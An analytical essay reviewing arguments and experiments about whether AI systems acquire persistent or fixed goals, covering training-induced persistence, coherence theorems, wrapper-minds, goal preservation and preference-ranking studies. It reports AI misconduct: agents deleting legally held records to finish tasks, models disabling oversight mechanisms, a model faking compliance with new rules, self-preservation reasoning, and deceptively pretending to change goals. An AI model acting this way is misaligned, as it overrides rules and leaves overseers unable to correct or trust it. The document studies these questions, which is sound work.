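Suppose developers train an agent to organise school reunions in thousands of simulations and reward it only if the party takes place. Sometimes the hall cancels. The agent gets no reward if it reports the problem and stops, but it does if it finds another hall, so training makes it more likely to look for one. The reward also reinforces charging the new hall to the school's credit card without permission, unless the grader notices. If developers do this with many kinds of task, the successful attempts will have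 little in common except that the agent kept going until the job was done. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, claims more generally that AI systems tend to become more driven as developers train them to be more effective.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* warns above all that training could produce a goal of self-preservation, because staying in operation helps with almost any other goal. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) argues that behaviour resembling self-preservation can arise as a side effect of training for competence, if the system also has tools and understands its situation. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports Rajamanoharan and Nanda's objection that the behaviour seen in the experiments behind such claims may come from conflicting instructions rather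 than any real aim.

Drexler raises the more basic objection that systems trained by reinforcement learning do not generally seek rewards. Rewards change a model's weights during training, and the trained model may have only habits that used to earn rewards. To tell a habit from a goal, we can look at what happens when persistence stops being useful. A system whose goal is to finish a job should keep working until the job is done, then stop.

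Dang, Just and Jia (2026), in *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training*, provide some evidence that persistence can be a habit learned in training. They trained a small model to imitate records of a stronger model's work on a computer, cutting each record off after 4,000 to 16,000 tokens. The model trained on the shortest records tended to give up too early. Extending the records to 12,000 tokens raised successful attempts from 78 to 111. Extending them to 16,000 produced 110 successes, but the average successful run grew from 10.8 steps to 12.7.

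Dang and colleagues call this over-persistence. The evidence is weak because the two models did not succeed at exactly the same tasks and the training used imitation instead of rewards. Still, extra steps that bring no extra success look more like a copied habit than a stronger goal.

Other agents stop too soon. In *Push Your Agent*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex to collect a set number of different items from software repositories. The agents completed many of the 50-item tasks, but only three of the nine 100-item tasks in each condition. In separate tests, a scaffold that kept track of verified items raised success to between 69% and 78%. The agents therefore probably stopped early at least partly because they had trouble keeping count, and developers could supply the missing persistence from outside the model.

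Lee, Hwang and colleagues studied what that persistence does when an agent ought to stop. They wrote three tasks that an agent could finish only by breaking a documented rule. In one, it had to shrink a collection of records below a size limit, which it could do only by deleting records under a legal hold. When the researchers added an instruction not to leave the task unfinished, and sent up to six reminders if the agent tried to stop, the share of runs with a violation rose from 29.2% to 58.3% across four models. For the one commercial model, it rose from 0% to 27.1%.

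Developers instruct models to persist at a task because doing so improves performance. OpenAI reports in its GPT-4.1 prompting guide that a set of reminders, including one to keep going until the user's query is completely resolved, raised the model's score on an internal software test by close to 20%.

The scaffold caused the extra persistence in this experiment, and Lee, Hwang and colleagues do not claim that training has the same effect. The agents may also have broken the rules because they put a user's instruction ahead of a rule in a document, not because they had a goal of finishing.

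The effect of questioning the agent supports this less alarming reading. Among the three open models, the violation rate was 68.8% when the agent worked alone with the persistence instruction. It fell to 41.7% when a scripted user kept asking whether the agent was confident in what it had just done, and why. If a system were strongly driven to finish, we would not expect a question that mentions no rule to have this effect. However, part of the fall may have come from the interruptions themselves, since one kind of user who asked no questions also lowered the rate to 47.2%. A user who told the agent to "just handle it" made little difference, at 65.3%.

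### Whose goal is it?

Much of the text that language models learn to continue is by or about people pursuing goals. To continue a story about a determined detective, a model has to write what the detective would do next. Some researchers therefore think of the model as a simulator that can produce many characters, and attribute the goals to the characters. Gwern thought the risk that a tool might develop dangerous drives while planning was mostly theoretical, until GPT-3, which had learned only to predict text, proved very good at playing the part of an agent.

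A model playing a character can make real plans toward the character's goal, even if that goal disappears when the character does, as with the chatbot that played a pirate. To predict what a skilled planner would do in an unfamiliar situation, the model has to do something like the planning itself. A scaffold can keep the character going for weeks by putting the same instructions into every prompt. Developers also train chatbots to play one character, the helpful assistant, in nearly every conversation. If that character has a goal everywhere it appears, there is little practical difference between its goal and the model's.

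Researchers can sometimes find out where a goal comes from by changing one part of the system at a time. Suppose an agent planning a reunion keeps inviting more people than the hall can hold. If it stops when someone deletes "get a big turnout" from its instructions, the goal came from the scaffold. If it stops when the prompt gives it the same task but a different role, the goal came from the character it was playing. If it keeps inviting too many people whatever its instructions and role, but another model in the same scaffold does not, training probably put the goal into the model. A goal in the model is the hardest to remove, because developers have to retrain the model and may not know whether it worked.

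Behaviour can also have more than one source. Lee, Hwang and colleagues' persistence instruction increased violations in all four models, so the scaffold contributed. But with that instruction, the commercial model broke the rules much less often than the open ones, so differences between the models also mattered.

### Do inconsistent choices lead to goals?

The last argument is based on coherence. An agent's choices are coherent if every outcome can be given a numerical score such that the agent always picks the option with the highest expected score. This scoring is called a utility function. Coherence theorems show that, under certain assumptions, an agent whose choices fit no utility function must sometimes do worse by its own standards than it could have. Some people concluded that very capable systems will be goal-directed, because they will have stopped making such mistakes.

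In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace (2021) defends a weaker version of this conclusion against the AI researcher Rohin Shah. One of her examples is an assistant program that buys its user a gym membership. It agrees to $5 a week, upgrades to $7 to add morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week for less access than the original $5 bought.

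Shah's objection is that any behaviour maximises some utility function, including this. Let *h* be a whole sequence of choices, and define

U(h) = 1 if *h* is what the program actually did, and 0 otherwise

The table compares this function with a more ordinary one. It assumes that evening access is worth $10 a week, daytime access $2 and morning classes $3.

| Choices | Weekly price | Value of access minus price | U(h) |
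|---|---|---|---|
| Buys nothing | $0 | $0 | 0 |
| Buys the basic membership | $5 | $7 | 0 |
| Buys it and upgrades | $7 | $8 | 0 |
| Buys it, upgrades and takes the discount | $6 | $4 | 1 |

The program's choice was optimal according to U, though poor by the ordinary measure. We could write a similar utility function for a creature that only twitches on the ground. Knowing that a system maximises some utility function therefore doesn't help us predict whether it will gather resources or resist interference. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* likewise concludes that coherence does not logically require goal-directedness.

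Grace accepts the logic but thinks it leaves out what is likely to happen. If the program cares about gym access and money, it is wasting money by its own standards, even if an observer can invent a utility function that fits its purchases. It might then revise its preferences, its makers might correct it, or a more consistent competitor might replace it. The most likely correction is a small change that makes the program weigh money against access consistently. The program is much less likely to end up valuing that exact series of purchases for its own sake. Such corrections would usually make a system more goal-directed, because it would no longer work against itself.

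Grace's argument is compatible with Shah's because she is concerned with probabilities and he with logical proof. She also admits that nobody knows how strong the pressure is. Humans are still inconsistent after hundreds of thousands of years, and the argument may not apply at all to a system that has tendencies but no preferences.

The pressure on language models to pursue goals probably comes mostly from developers and customers. A model whose weights stay fixed during use can save notes in its scaffold's memory, but it cannot change the preferences it learned in training. Developers can change them by rewarding good outcomes and penalising waste, and customers can choose less wasteful products. Coherence therefore seems more like a possible result of training and demand than a separate force. Hägele and colleagues found that several models became less consistent the longer they reasoned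 or acted, which suggests that these pressures haven't yet made models consistent over long tasks.

### Goals that nobody specified

LawZero uses both imitation and training to explain implicit agency, meaning goal-directed behaviour that the designers did not specify. Implicit agency comes from drives inside the model, whereas explicit agency comes from a visible part of the system, such as a loop that tells the model to keep acting until the task is done. LawZero argues that pretraining creates the beginnings of these drives by teaching a model to imitate people, who generally do not want to die, and that reinforcement learning strengthens them. It cites a July 2024 paper by Margaret Li and colleagues on how reinforcement learning makes a model worse at predicting the full range of human text but makes it behave more like a coherent agent.

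The account is plausible, but LawZero uses it to explain several kinds of misbehaviour that may have different causes. In one example, researchers told models to pursue a goal "at all costs", and the models disabled the mechanisms for overseeing them. The researchers had specified the goal, and only the methods were unexpected. In another, a Claude model went along with new rules only to avoid the consequences of refusing. The preferences behind this came from Anthropic's earlier training, which had aimed to make it helpful, honest and harmless. Both cases are worrying, but LawZero's claim fits better when a model tries to avoid being shut down without being told to.

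### When people supply the goals

A model with no goals could still help cause a catastrophe, because people can supply the goals and the plans. The computer worm Stuxnet had no goals, but it damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges because people chose the target and spent years preparing the attack. A government agency could do something similar on a much larger scale by asking a sufficiently capable model to find weaknesses in a power grid, write the code to exploit them and prepare a cover story. Drexler lists misuse among the risks of AI services, and Gwern quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warning that even a question-answering system that works exactly as intended would give its operator immense power.

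This danger could arrive sooner than one from a system with its own goals, because the model needs only ability. The people and the model together still form an agent, but the goals come from the people. Controlling access to the model and investigating its users might therefore prevent an attack, while removing unwanted goals from the model would not. The attackers also have to communicate and spend money, which leaves evidence. They can direct only so many systems at once, so, like the school secretary, they have a reason to stop approving every step.

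## Would a goal-directed system come to have a fixed goal?

A system can pursue goals without having one goal that never changes. People change careers, religions and hobbies, and an AI agent could organise a school reunion one week and audit the school's accounts the next. But much of the writing on AI safety assumes that a very capable system would be more single-minded. In June 2022, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist spelled out what this writing assumes: that the system has a single terminal goal; that the goal is a fixed part of its structure, so nothing the system learns or thinks can alter it; and that an outermost process decides which of the system's skills to use and when, always in service of that goal.

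Using a skill can involve pursuing an aim other than the system's terminal goal. In the standard example, that goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. If the system plays chess, it looks for winning moves, because it cannot choose a move from its terminal goal alone. But it plays only while chess somehow leads to paperclips, and no amount of playing could make it care about chess for its own sake.

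nostalgebraist asked why training or natural selection would produce such a structure, and why its goal would never change. Humans became far more capable than other apes without it. Our goals shift over a lifetime, we often welcome the shift, and our ability to plan works for whatever goal we have at the time. In a follow-up, nostalgebraist called systems with the fixed structure "wrapper-minds" and compared them with a child who loves spaceships. At eighteen the child may love engineering, and at thirty theoretical physics. A wrapper-mind would gain all the abilities of the adult but use them for the eight-year-old's idea of a spaceship, even after it understood how confused that idea was.

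A wrapper-mind can have a complex goal, such as a thousand aims that each have an exact, permanent weight. In practice, the important question is whether anyone can change a system's goals by argument or correction. nostalgebraist thought a powerful wrapper-mind would be disastrous even if it shared most of our preferences, because it would push whatever its goal left out to an extreme.

### Keeping a goal and acquiring one

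The best-known argument about fixed goals concerns a system that already has one. Steve Omohundro (2008) and Nick Bostrom (2012) argued that such a system would try to protect its goal. Häggström (2021) explains why in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, using the example of a paperclip maximiser that considers switching to the goal of preserving ecosystems. It can judge which goal is better only by the number of paperclips each would lead to. Keeping its current goal will nearly always lead to more, so it doesn't switch.

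This argument does not explain how the system came to have a fixed goal, and it assumes that the system judges its whole future by the goal it has now. Let V₀ be the system's present way of valuing outcomes, V_t its way of valuing them on day *t*, and s_t the state of the world on that day. A system that protects its goal maximises

Σ V₀(s_t)

A different system might maximise

Σ V_t(s_t)

which values each day by whatever goal the system has on that day. Suppose a machine can make 10 paperclips a day for ten days, or make 10 on the first day and then switch to wanting and making cakes, at 20 a day. The choice depends on how it counts:

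| What the system counts | Keeps its goal | Switches to cakes | Its choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paperclips over all ten days | 100 | 10 | Keep |
| Each day's output, by that day's goal | 100 | 190 | Switch |
| Paperclips on the first day only | 10 | 10 | Either |

The kind of system in the middle row would be strange, because it would give itself the easiest goal imaginable if it could. But it shows that a system could have a goal without protecting it.

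Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, go further and deny that rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. In one of their examples, Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days, but she will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a button. She doesn't press it, and on the second day she doesn't paint. By then she no longer has the goal, so they argue that she never fails to pursue a goal she has at the time.

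A critic replied that Marian makes her mistake on the first day, when she still wants a blue wall and gives up something she needs in order to get one. That seems right if her goal is the finished wall. Southan answers that a later failure doesn't matter if she no longer has the goal when it happens, which amounts to judging the future by the goals she will have then. He also accepts that keeping a goal usually makes success more likely, and that AI systems may have other reasons to keep theirs. So the dispute is partly about what it means to have a goal, and it leaves open which way of judging the future a trained system would learn.

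A system with several goals may also have less reason to protect any one of them. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) makes this point about self-preservation, which is supposed to help with almost any goal. Something that helps an agent achieve one goal may not help it achieve the whole set. If an agent planning a school reunion wants a good party and also wants to stop whenever the school secretary tells it to, ignoring her helps the party but may well be worse for its goals overall.

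### Alice and the werewolf

Rob Bensinger, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, suggested in reply to nostalgebraist that goals start out unstable and that some process, such as training or a system's changes to itself, then makes them more stable. This would happen because stable goals give a system more influence over the future. Even while its goals were unstable, a system would prefer at each moment to have one goal from then on, although which goal it preferred would change over time.

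In Bensinger's example, Alice turns into a werewolf at every full moon. Human-Alice and werewolf-Alice want very different things, so human-Alice has reason to chain up the werewolf, cure herself or change what the werewolf wants. The two could also agree to become a single new agent with a compromise goal, so that they stop wasting effort undoing each other's work.

Some invented numbers show when each outcome makes sense. Suppose Alice has £100 a month. While her two selves fight, they waste £80 on chains and repairs, and each gets £10 worth of what it wants. A compromise would waste nothing and give human-Alice £60 and the werewolf £40. A successful cure would give human-Alice all £100, and a failed cure would leave them fighting. If *p* is the chance that the cure works, human-Alice should try it when

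100p + 10(1 − p) > 60

or when *p* is above about 56%. If neither self is confident of winning, they should compromise, and if one is confident, it should take over. Alice ends up with a single stable goal in both cases.

This argument answers nostalgebraist's first question better than goal preservation does, but it needs several assumptions. Each self must care about what happens while the other is in control, foresee the change, be able to prevent it, and dislike it. Human-Alice would pay to avoid becoming a werewolf, but she might also pay to go to university, which could change what she wants just as deeply. If the argument is right, she will resist only the changes she objects to beforehand. She could therefore make permanent a way of revising her goals rather than any particular goal.

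Present language models also lack most of Alice's options. They cannot rewrite their own preferences during use, so they would have to influence their later training or help build their successors. Some people expect that even a capable system with changeable goals would eventually build a wrapper-mind, because nothing else would use the world's resources as efficiently. One forum reply was that such a system could copy itself instead, which would avoid the risk of building a successor with the wrong goal.

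### Could training produce a fixed goal directly?

Thane Ruthenis, in *In defense of wrapper minds*, argues that ordinary training pushes systems toward a fixed goal even without self-modification. Call the function that scores the system's behaviour in training R. In one familiar environment, habits are enough to score well, just as a calculator can do arithmetic perfectly without having a goal. But if training moves the system among many complex environments, including ones it has never seen, any fixed set of habits will fail to match R somewhere. Training would then have to build a mechanism that works out new habits as needed, and direct it at R or something close to it. Any other goal would sometimes use up effort or resources that the system needed, so training would gradually remove it.

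Researchers trained a simulated mouse to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always near the same corner, and it learned to go to the corner. Ruthenis expects that with enough variety in the mazes, training would produce a mouse that looks for cheese instead. Overall, he expects a complicated movement toward wrapper-minds, which might stop halfway, as it did with humans. He doesn't claim that training will produce perfect ones.

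Critics of the post replied that a system may need no further correction even if it isn't a wrapper-mind. If training consisted only of playing chess and crossing rooms, a collection of habits that won at chess and crossed rooms safely would also score perfectly. Ruthenis says that enough variety in training would rule out such collections, but nobody knows how much is enough. If it took a trillion training episodes, a capable system might find a way to stop training from changing it long before then, while it had some other goal.

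Critics also pointed out that many goals could share the mechanism for working out new habits. A person can use the same planning ability to win a chess game and then cook dinner. Ruthenis agrees that humans are not wrapper-minds, but thinks they can act like them for a while. His argument therefore better explains why varied training would produce a general planner than why that planner would always serve the same goal.

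Chatbot developers reward a model for organising a reunion when one user asks for it and for finding a bug when another does. A model that adopts whatever goal its instructions contain would do well throughout this training. The user could replace that goal at any time, so the model would not behave like a paperclip maximiser, even if "do what the instructions ask" counts as a fixed goal. However, a model that cared about something else and understood the training could behave in the same way until it had a reason not to, so success in training doesn't show which kind of model a developer has built.

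### What does a money pump prove?

The remaining route to a fixed goal relies on the idea that a capable system would not let anyone exploit inconsistencies in its preferences. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, examines this argument in detail, using an agent that prefers a banana to an apple, a carrot to a banana, and an apple to a carrot. It will pay a penny for each exchange it likes. Suppose it starts with an apple and £1:

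| Exchange | What it gives | What it gets | Money left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Apple and 1p | Banana | 99p |
| 2 | Banana and 1p | Carrot | 98p |
| 3 | Carrot and 1p | Apple | 97p |
| 99 | Carrot and 1p | Apple | 1p |

After 99 exchanges, the agent has the same apple and has lost 99 pence. Philosophers call this a money pump. An agent with these preferences will lose money if someone keeps offering these exchanges and the agent keeps accepting them.

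But the agent may instead have preferred a banana on Monday, a carrot on Tuesday and an apple on Wednesday, and paid a penny each day for exactly what it wanted. These preferences contain no cycle, so we cannot tell from trades alone whether an agent is inconsistent or has tastes that depend on the date. Being consistent at each moment is also different from having the same goal over time. An agent could have consistent preferences on Monday, change character completely overnight, and have consistent preferences again on Tuesday. It might lose money by selling things on Monday that it buys back on Tuesday, but we also need Bensinger's argument to treat that loss as a reason for keeping its goal fixed.

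The full argument from exploitation aims to show that a capable system will act as if it maximises expected utility. This means always choosing the act *a* with the highest value of

EU(a) = Σ Cr(s) · U(s, a)

Here Cr(s) is the probability the agent gives to each possible state of the world *s*, and U(s, a) is how much it values the result of the act in that state. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences fit this formula if and only if they satisfy four conditions:

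- **Completeness:** given any two options, the agent prefers one of them or is exactly indifferent.
- **Transitivity:** if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- **Independence:** if it prefers A to B, it also prefers a chance of A to the same chance of B, when it would otherwise get the same third thing.
- **Continuity:** if it prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is better than B, and some other gamble between them is worse.

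The argument depends on there being a money pump against any agent that violates one of these conditions. Bales finds none for agents that violate continuity. Suppose an agent dreads C so much that it will pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk of it, a 0.1% risk, or even a one-in-a-billion risk. That may seem excessive, but each penny removes a risk of C, so nobody has forced the agent into a certain loss.

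He also doubts that capable systems would avoid every money pump. An exploitable preference costs nothing unless somebody knows about it, wants to exploit it and can offer the right trades. A perfectly consistent agent can still lose its money to fraud or threats. Company boards are a real example. Suppose three directors rank three plans as follows:

| Director | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
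|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Z | X | Y |
| 2 | X | Y | Z |
| 3 | Y | Z | X |

A majority of the directors prefers X to Y, a majority prefers Y to Z, and a majority prefers Z to X. The board's preferences form a cycle, like those of the agent with the fruit, even though each director's preferences are consistent. Many companies still use majority voting and survive fierce competition, presumably because its benefits outweigh this weakness.

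An agent can also make things worse by its own standards if it makes its preferences consistent. Suppose an AI system prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and builds a successor without the cycle, which prefers A to C. The successor will spend resources to replace C with A, which its maker considers a change for the worse. This is a problem for the idea that systems will make their own preferences consistent, because removing a cycle means giving up something the system prefers.

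The conclusion would also predict little without further knowledge of what the system values, because any behaviour maximises some utility function. Bales accepts the weaker claim that the risk of exploitation may push AI systems toward consistency, especially in situations they meet often and where exploitation is a serious danger. This is reasonable, but it is much weaker than the claim that a system would come to have one permanent goal.

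### Preferences with gaps

The philosopher Elliott Thornley disputes completeness in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023). He examined the theorems that AI safety writers cite for the coherence argument and found none that proves an agent must either maximise expected utility or choose strategies that are worse by its own standards. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, for instance, does not cover exploitation. The complete class theorem does compare strategies in this way, but it assumes completeness and transitivity.

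An agent's preferences are incomplete if, for some pair of options, it neither prefers one nor is exactly indifferent between them. Thornley's example is a choice between a Fabergé egg and a lost wedding album. Someone who was exactly indifferent would choose the egg if it came with an extra dollar. Many people would still be unable to decide, so they have what Thornley calls a preferential gap.

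Such an agent could lose money through a series of trades. It could give up the egg and a dollar for the album, since it does not prefer either, and then give up the album for the egg alone, leaving it a dollar poorer. It can prevent this by never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. Having turned down the egg and a dollar, it would refuse the egg alone. Thornley shows that if an agent's strict preferences are transitive, and it knows what offers are coming and plans for them, this rule protects it from every money pump of this kind without ever making it act against a preference.

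One commenter replied that a trader could still move the agent between options it can't compare, in whichever direction completes a profitable cycle, because the agent would have no reason to object, but Thornley's rule would give it one. The reply works against an agent that forgets what it turned down, as a language model easily could if its scaffold deletes old history. Bales suspects that the money pump for completeness succeeds when the purpose is only to predict an agent's behaviour, though he doesn't argue for this. Another commenter wanted a realistic example of a powerful and useful system that had incomplete preferences without looking foolish.

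A system made of several parts might be such a case. For example, a reunion agent could have one part that ranks plans by turnout and another that ranks them by cost, and change its plan only if the new one is better on at least one ranking and worse on neither. It has many preferential gaps, because the rankings often disagree. But nobody can lead it through a series of changes back to the same plan with less money, because the part that ranks by cost would block any change that lost money. *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* makes a similar point that competition in a market prevents people from extracting free money, although the market as a whole need not act like one agent with one goal.

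A character in the dialogue objects that very capable AI systems would not pass up free gains, and the reunion agent does. Suppose these are the effects of two possible changes:

| Change | Turnout part | Cost part |
|---|---|---|
| Bigger hall | +3 | −1 |
| Simpler menu | −1 | +3 |
| Both together | +2 | +2 |

One part or the other will block each change if the agent considers them one at a time, but both parts gain if they bargain over the whole package. The more they bargain this way, the more they need a steady rate of exchange between turnout and cost. Having such a rate makes the agent start to behave as though it had a single utility function. An agent with an internal market can therefore avoid money pumps without having a single goal, but its parts still have some reason to move toward one.

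### Values that depend on the situation

The AI researcher Quintin Pope replied to nostalgebraist that training is unlikely to give a system one separate "true" goal. He expects a learning system to have a range of values, with different ones active in different situations, and the range to change as the system meets new situations. For example, a person with ordinary values such as "don't steal" and "be nice" may find that they don't help her much in choosing a charity. She might then consider utilitarianism, the view that she should do whatever produces the most well-being. If utilitarianism implied that she should steal for the greater good, her older values would make her reluctant, and she might accept a modified version or apply it only to questions about charity.

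On this view, an AI system's values could partly match ours, and a small mismatch need not be disastrous. Pope thinks this kind of moral reflection will be common among learning systems, not just humans. But he also thinks a system's competing values, if sophisticated enough, should settle into a joint policy that makes the system act as though it had a utility function. This resembles Alice's compromise with the werewolf. Pope and Bensinger therefore disagree more about how much of the original variety in a capable system's values would survive than about whether the system would become consistent.

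Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, proposes building systems that are uncertain about their own goal. The system's task is to satisfy people's preferences, but it has to learn what those are. Suppose a reunion agent is considering a live broadcast of the party. It thinks there is a 95% chance that the guests would like this, worth 10 points, and a 5% chance that they would hate it, at a cost of 1,000. Going ahead without asking has an expected value of

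0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 1,000 = −40.5

If asking costs one point and the agent goes ahead only when the guests agree, the expected value is

0.95 × 10 − 1 = 8.5

So the agent asks, but by the same calculation an agent that was 99.99% sure would not, whether or not its confidence was justified. Russell's design also has a fixed aim, to satisfy people's preferences, so an agent built this way could count as a wrapper-mind, with people supplying the details of its goal. It is safer than a paperclip maximiser only while it learns from people in the right way and remains unsure enough to listen.

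### When changing a goal serves the goal

A system that judges everything by its present goal can still have reason to change that goal. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) notes that an agent might change its goals so that it always honours contracts, because other agents would then be more willing to deal with it. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) develop this idea at length in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*.

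Suppose a paperclip maximiser would gain 10 paperclips if Priya helped it, and it promises her a reward that would use up 3. Once she has helped, giving her the reward would only reduce the number of paperclips. Priya can see this, so she refuses to help and the system gains nothing. If the system visibly changes its utility function so that breaking the promise would be worse than losing 3 paperclips, she helps, it gives her the reward, and it ends up 7 paperclips better off by its original standard.

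Miller and colleagues give three conditions that would apply in most such cases. The system must expect the change to serve its old goal better, it must care how other agents treat it, and those agents must be able to see at least part of its goal. A threat can also meet these conditions. In Häggström's example, a more powerful AI system can read the paperclip maximiser's source code and orders it to care about ecosystems instead. The maximiser has little to gain from refusing if that would mean no paperclips at all.

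A series of goal changes that each seem reasonable can lead to a terrible result by the standard of the original goal. In another example from Miller and colleagues, a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser form an alliance, and each changes its goal to value both products equally. They then meet a more powerful system that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips, and it threatens war unless they adopt its goal. They agree, because by their shared goal the extra thumbtacks are worth more than the lost paperclips. The former paperclip maximiser now wants to rid the universe of paperclips, although it made both changes voluntarily and judged each to be an improvement by the goal it had at the time.

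The system could have prevented this by also resolving never to accept a change that its original goal would reject, but its partner would then have had less reason to trust it. It might do better still by pretending to change, so other agents would demand proof that the change was real. How strongly a system tends to preserve its goal therefore depends on its surroundings. The tendency is strongest in a system that is much more powerful than everything around it and doesn't need anyone's trust.

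### Would a sudden gain in agency make a fixed goal more likely?

Nobody has tested whether closing an agency overhang quickly makes a model's goals more fixed, so any answer has to be an inference from these arguments.

One reason to expect a fixed goal is that a language model may understand the arguments for protecting a goal before it can act on them. People have discussed goal preservation, retraining and self-modification online for years, and models learn from such text. If a model suddenly became able to carry out long plans, it could in principle reflect on its goals and start protecting them almost at once. If planning and self-understanding developed slowly together, developers would have more time to notice an unwanted aim and train it away. But to protect a goal, a model would also need a lasting preference about the future, which knowing the arguments does not give it, and some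 means of influencing its training or its successors.

The starting point of a quick conversion suggests the opposite. A new scaffold leaves the weights unchanged, and a short training run on a few dozen examples probably changes them little. The resulting agent would still have learned from text by millions of people with conflicting aims, and could still play many characters. By Ruthenis's argument, removing the competing aims takes long training in many environments. If that is right, developers who close the gap slowly, with extensive reinforcement learning, would push the system harder toward a single goal than those who close it with a scaffold. This is also inference, but it depends on fewer unknowns than the story about early reflection, since it does not assume the new agent has any plan for its own goals.

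Speed also matters because a system that quickly gets far ahead of the rest may keep its original goal. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (2026) argues that competition would wear down a narrow goal such as making paperclips. A system with such a goal has to keep translating "paperclip" into new terms as its understanding of physics improves, and it may lose to rivals that value intelligence and flexibility directly. One commenter doubted that intelligence always wins, since ants are very successful without much of it. The essay concedes that a system with a crude goal might win so quickly that it could shut down the competition first. Miller and colleagues likewise think that a system which quickly became the most powerful agent would probably keep its goal, because it would have no need to bargain.

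If a cheap scaffold could turn existing models into capable agents, many people could use it at about the same time, and the resulting agents would have to deal with one another. If the change required a secret training run at one company, the resulting system might have no equals for a while. Even if the change were equally fast in both cases, the many agents could end up bargaining and changing their goals, while the single system could protect the goal it already had.

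## What goals do present systems pursue, and how stable are they?

A system with one fixed terminal goal should make choices that fit a single ranking of outcomes, keep to that goal throughout a long task, and tend to fail in the same direction. Researchers have looked for each of these signs in language models, mostly in separate experiments on different models.

### Do a model's choices fit one ranking?

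Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the legal right to own property, and made them choose one. They asked about each pair in both orders, because models often favour an option for its position. They then looked for the scores that best explained the choices. Each outcome *x* has an average score μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), which allows for inconsistent answers. The chance that the model chooses *x* over *y* is

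P(x over y) = Φ([μ(x) − μ(y)] / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the gap between the scores into a probability. If the two variances add up to one, a one-point lead for *x* means the model chooses it 84% of the time, and a two-point lead means 98%.

The scores predicted larger models' choices better than smaller models'. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of all sets of three outcomes formed a cycle, like the apple, banana and carrot in the money pump, compared with a quarter if a model chose by tossing coins. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest score more than 60% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that models have value systems in a meaningful sense and that some of these values are alarming. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would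 trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Larger models also gave lower scores to futures in which their strongest preferences were reversed, though the study did not show any model resisting such a change.

This is roughly what the coherence arguments predict for capable systems. But a consistent ranking falls well short of a terminal goal, since someone can rank 500 outcomes in a survey without trying to bring about the top one. Critics have also questioned whether the rankings reflect the model's preferences or the way the researchers asked the questions. One forum user re-ran a comparison in which GPT-4o appeared to value one atheist's life as much as 5.9 Christians' lives. When the question stated that the people not saved would die, the figure fell to 1.4.

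Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, tested more systematically whether models' preferences stay stable across contexts. Mazeika and colleagues had checked that their results survived rewording, translation and irrelevant added text, but had not varied the model's task. Trhlik and colleagues had five models make over 1.2 million choices, either with no context or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The broad order of the outcomes stayed the same, but the exchange rates between them, such as how many lives in one region equal one life in another, shifted by a median factor of 2.47. If a model treated one life as worth two others in one context, a shift of that size could make it worth about five in another.

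When the models compared countries, the most capable one, Claude Sonnet 4.6, changed its rankings significantly in 33 of 60 comparisons between contexts. The smallest, Llama-3.1-8B, did so in 15. Real differences are easier to detect in a less erratic model, which may explain part of that gap. A model writing a video script may also choose what suits the script, much as the pirate chatbot sought treasure only while playing a pirate. Either way, a ranking from one context is poor evidence of a goal the model would pursue in every context.

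### Several rankings at once

A model's answers can also look consistent on average when no single ranking produced them. Suppose that a model judges which of two jokes is funnier, and that it answers from one of three rankings, chosen at random each time:

| Ranking, funniest first | Share of answers | A over B | B over C | A over C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 60% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B, C, A | 20% | No | Yes | No |
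| C, A, B | 20% | Yes | No | No |
| All answers together | 100% | 80% | 80% | 60% |

A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and A usually beats C, so the totals contain no cycle. But if the model's choices came from one ranking plus random noise, A should beat C at least 80% of the time, because the gap between A and C would be at least as large as the gap between A and B or between B and C. A beats C only 60% of the time, so one ranking plus random noise can't explain the choices.

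In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) looked for this pattern in seven open-weight models. In nearly every case, they found more of it than any single noisy ranking could explain, even after allowing for question wording and option order. A mixture of several rankings often predicted new choices better than a single ranking did. They suggest that a model is more like a parliament than a single agent, because it has learned from millions of writers with incompatible values.

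Their own results give a reason for caution about that idea. One task was to say which of two American cities has more people, which has nothing to do with values, yet describing OLMo 3 7B's answers took the equivalent of nearly five rankings. The need for several rankings can evidently come from patchy knowledge or competing rules of thumb. Gemma 4 31B's answers needed only one ranking for a set of moral dilemmas and about three for jokes. The number of rankings varies with the model and the subject, and a single ranking on one subject doesn't show that a model has one on others.

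### Will a model work for what it prefers?

In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) made models carry out the tasks they chose. The 20 models chose between short and long versions of a task, between questions to answer, and between pieces of professional work. More capable models had stronger preferences and fewer cycles, which supports the trend that Mazeika and colleagues reported. The most capable model tested was GPT-5.4, so the evidence for this trend extends well into 2026 but does not cover the GPT-6 models.

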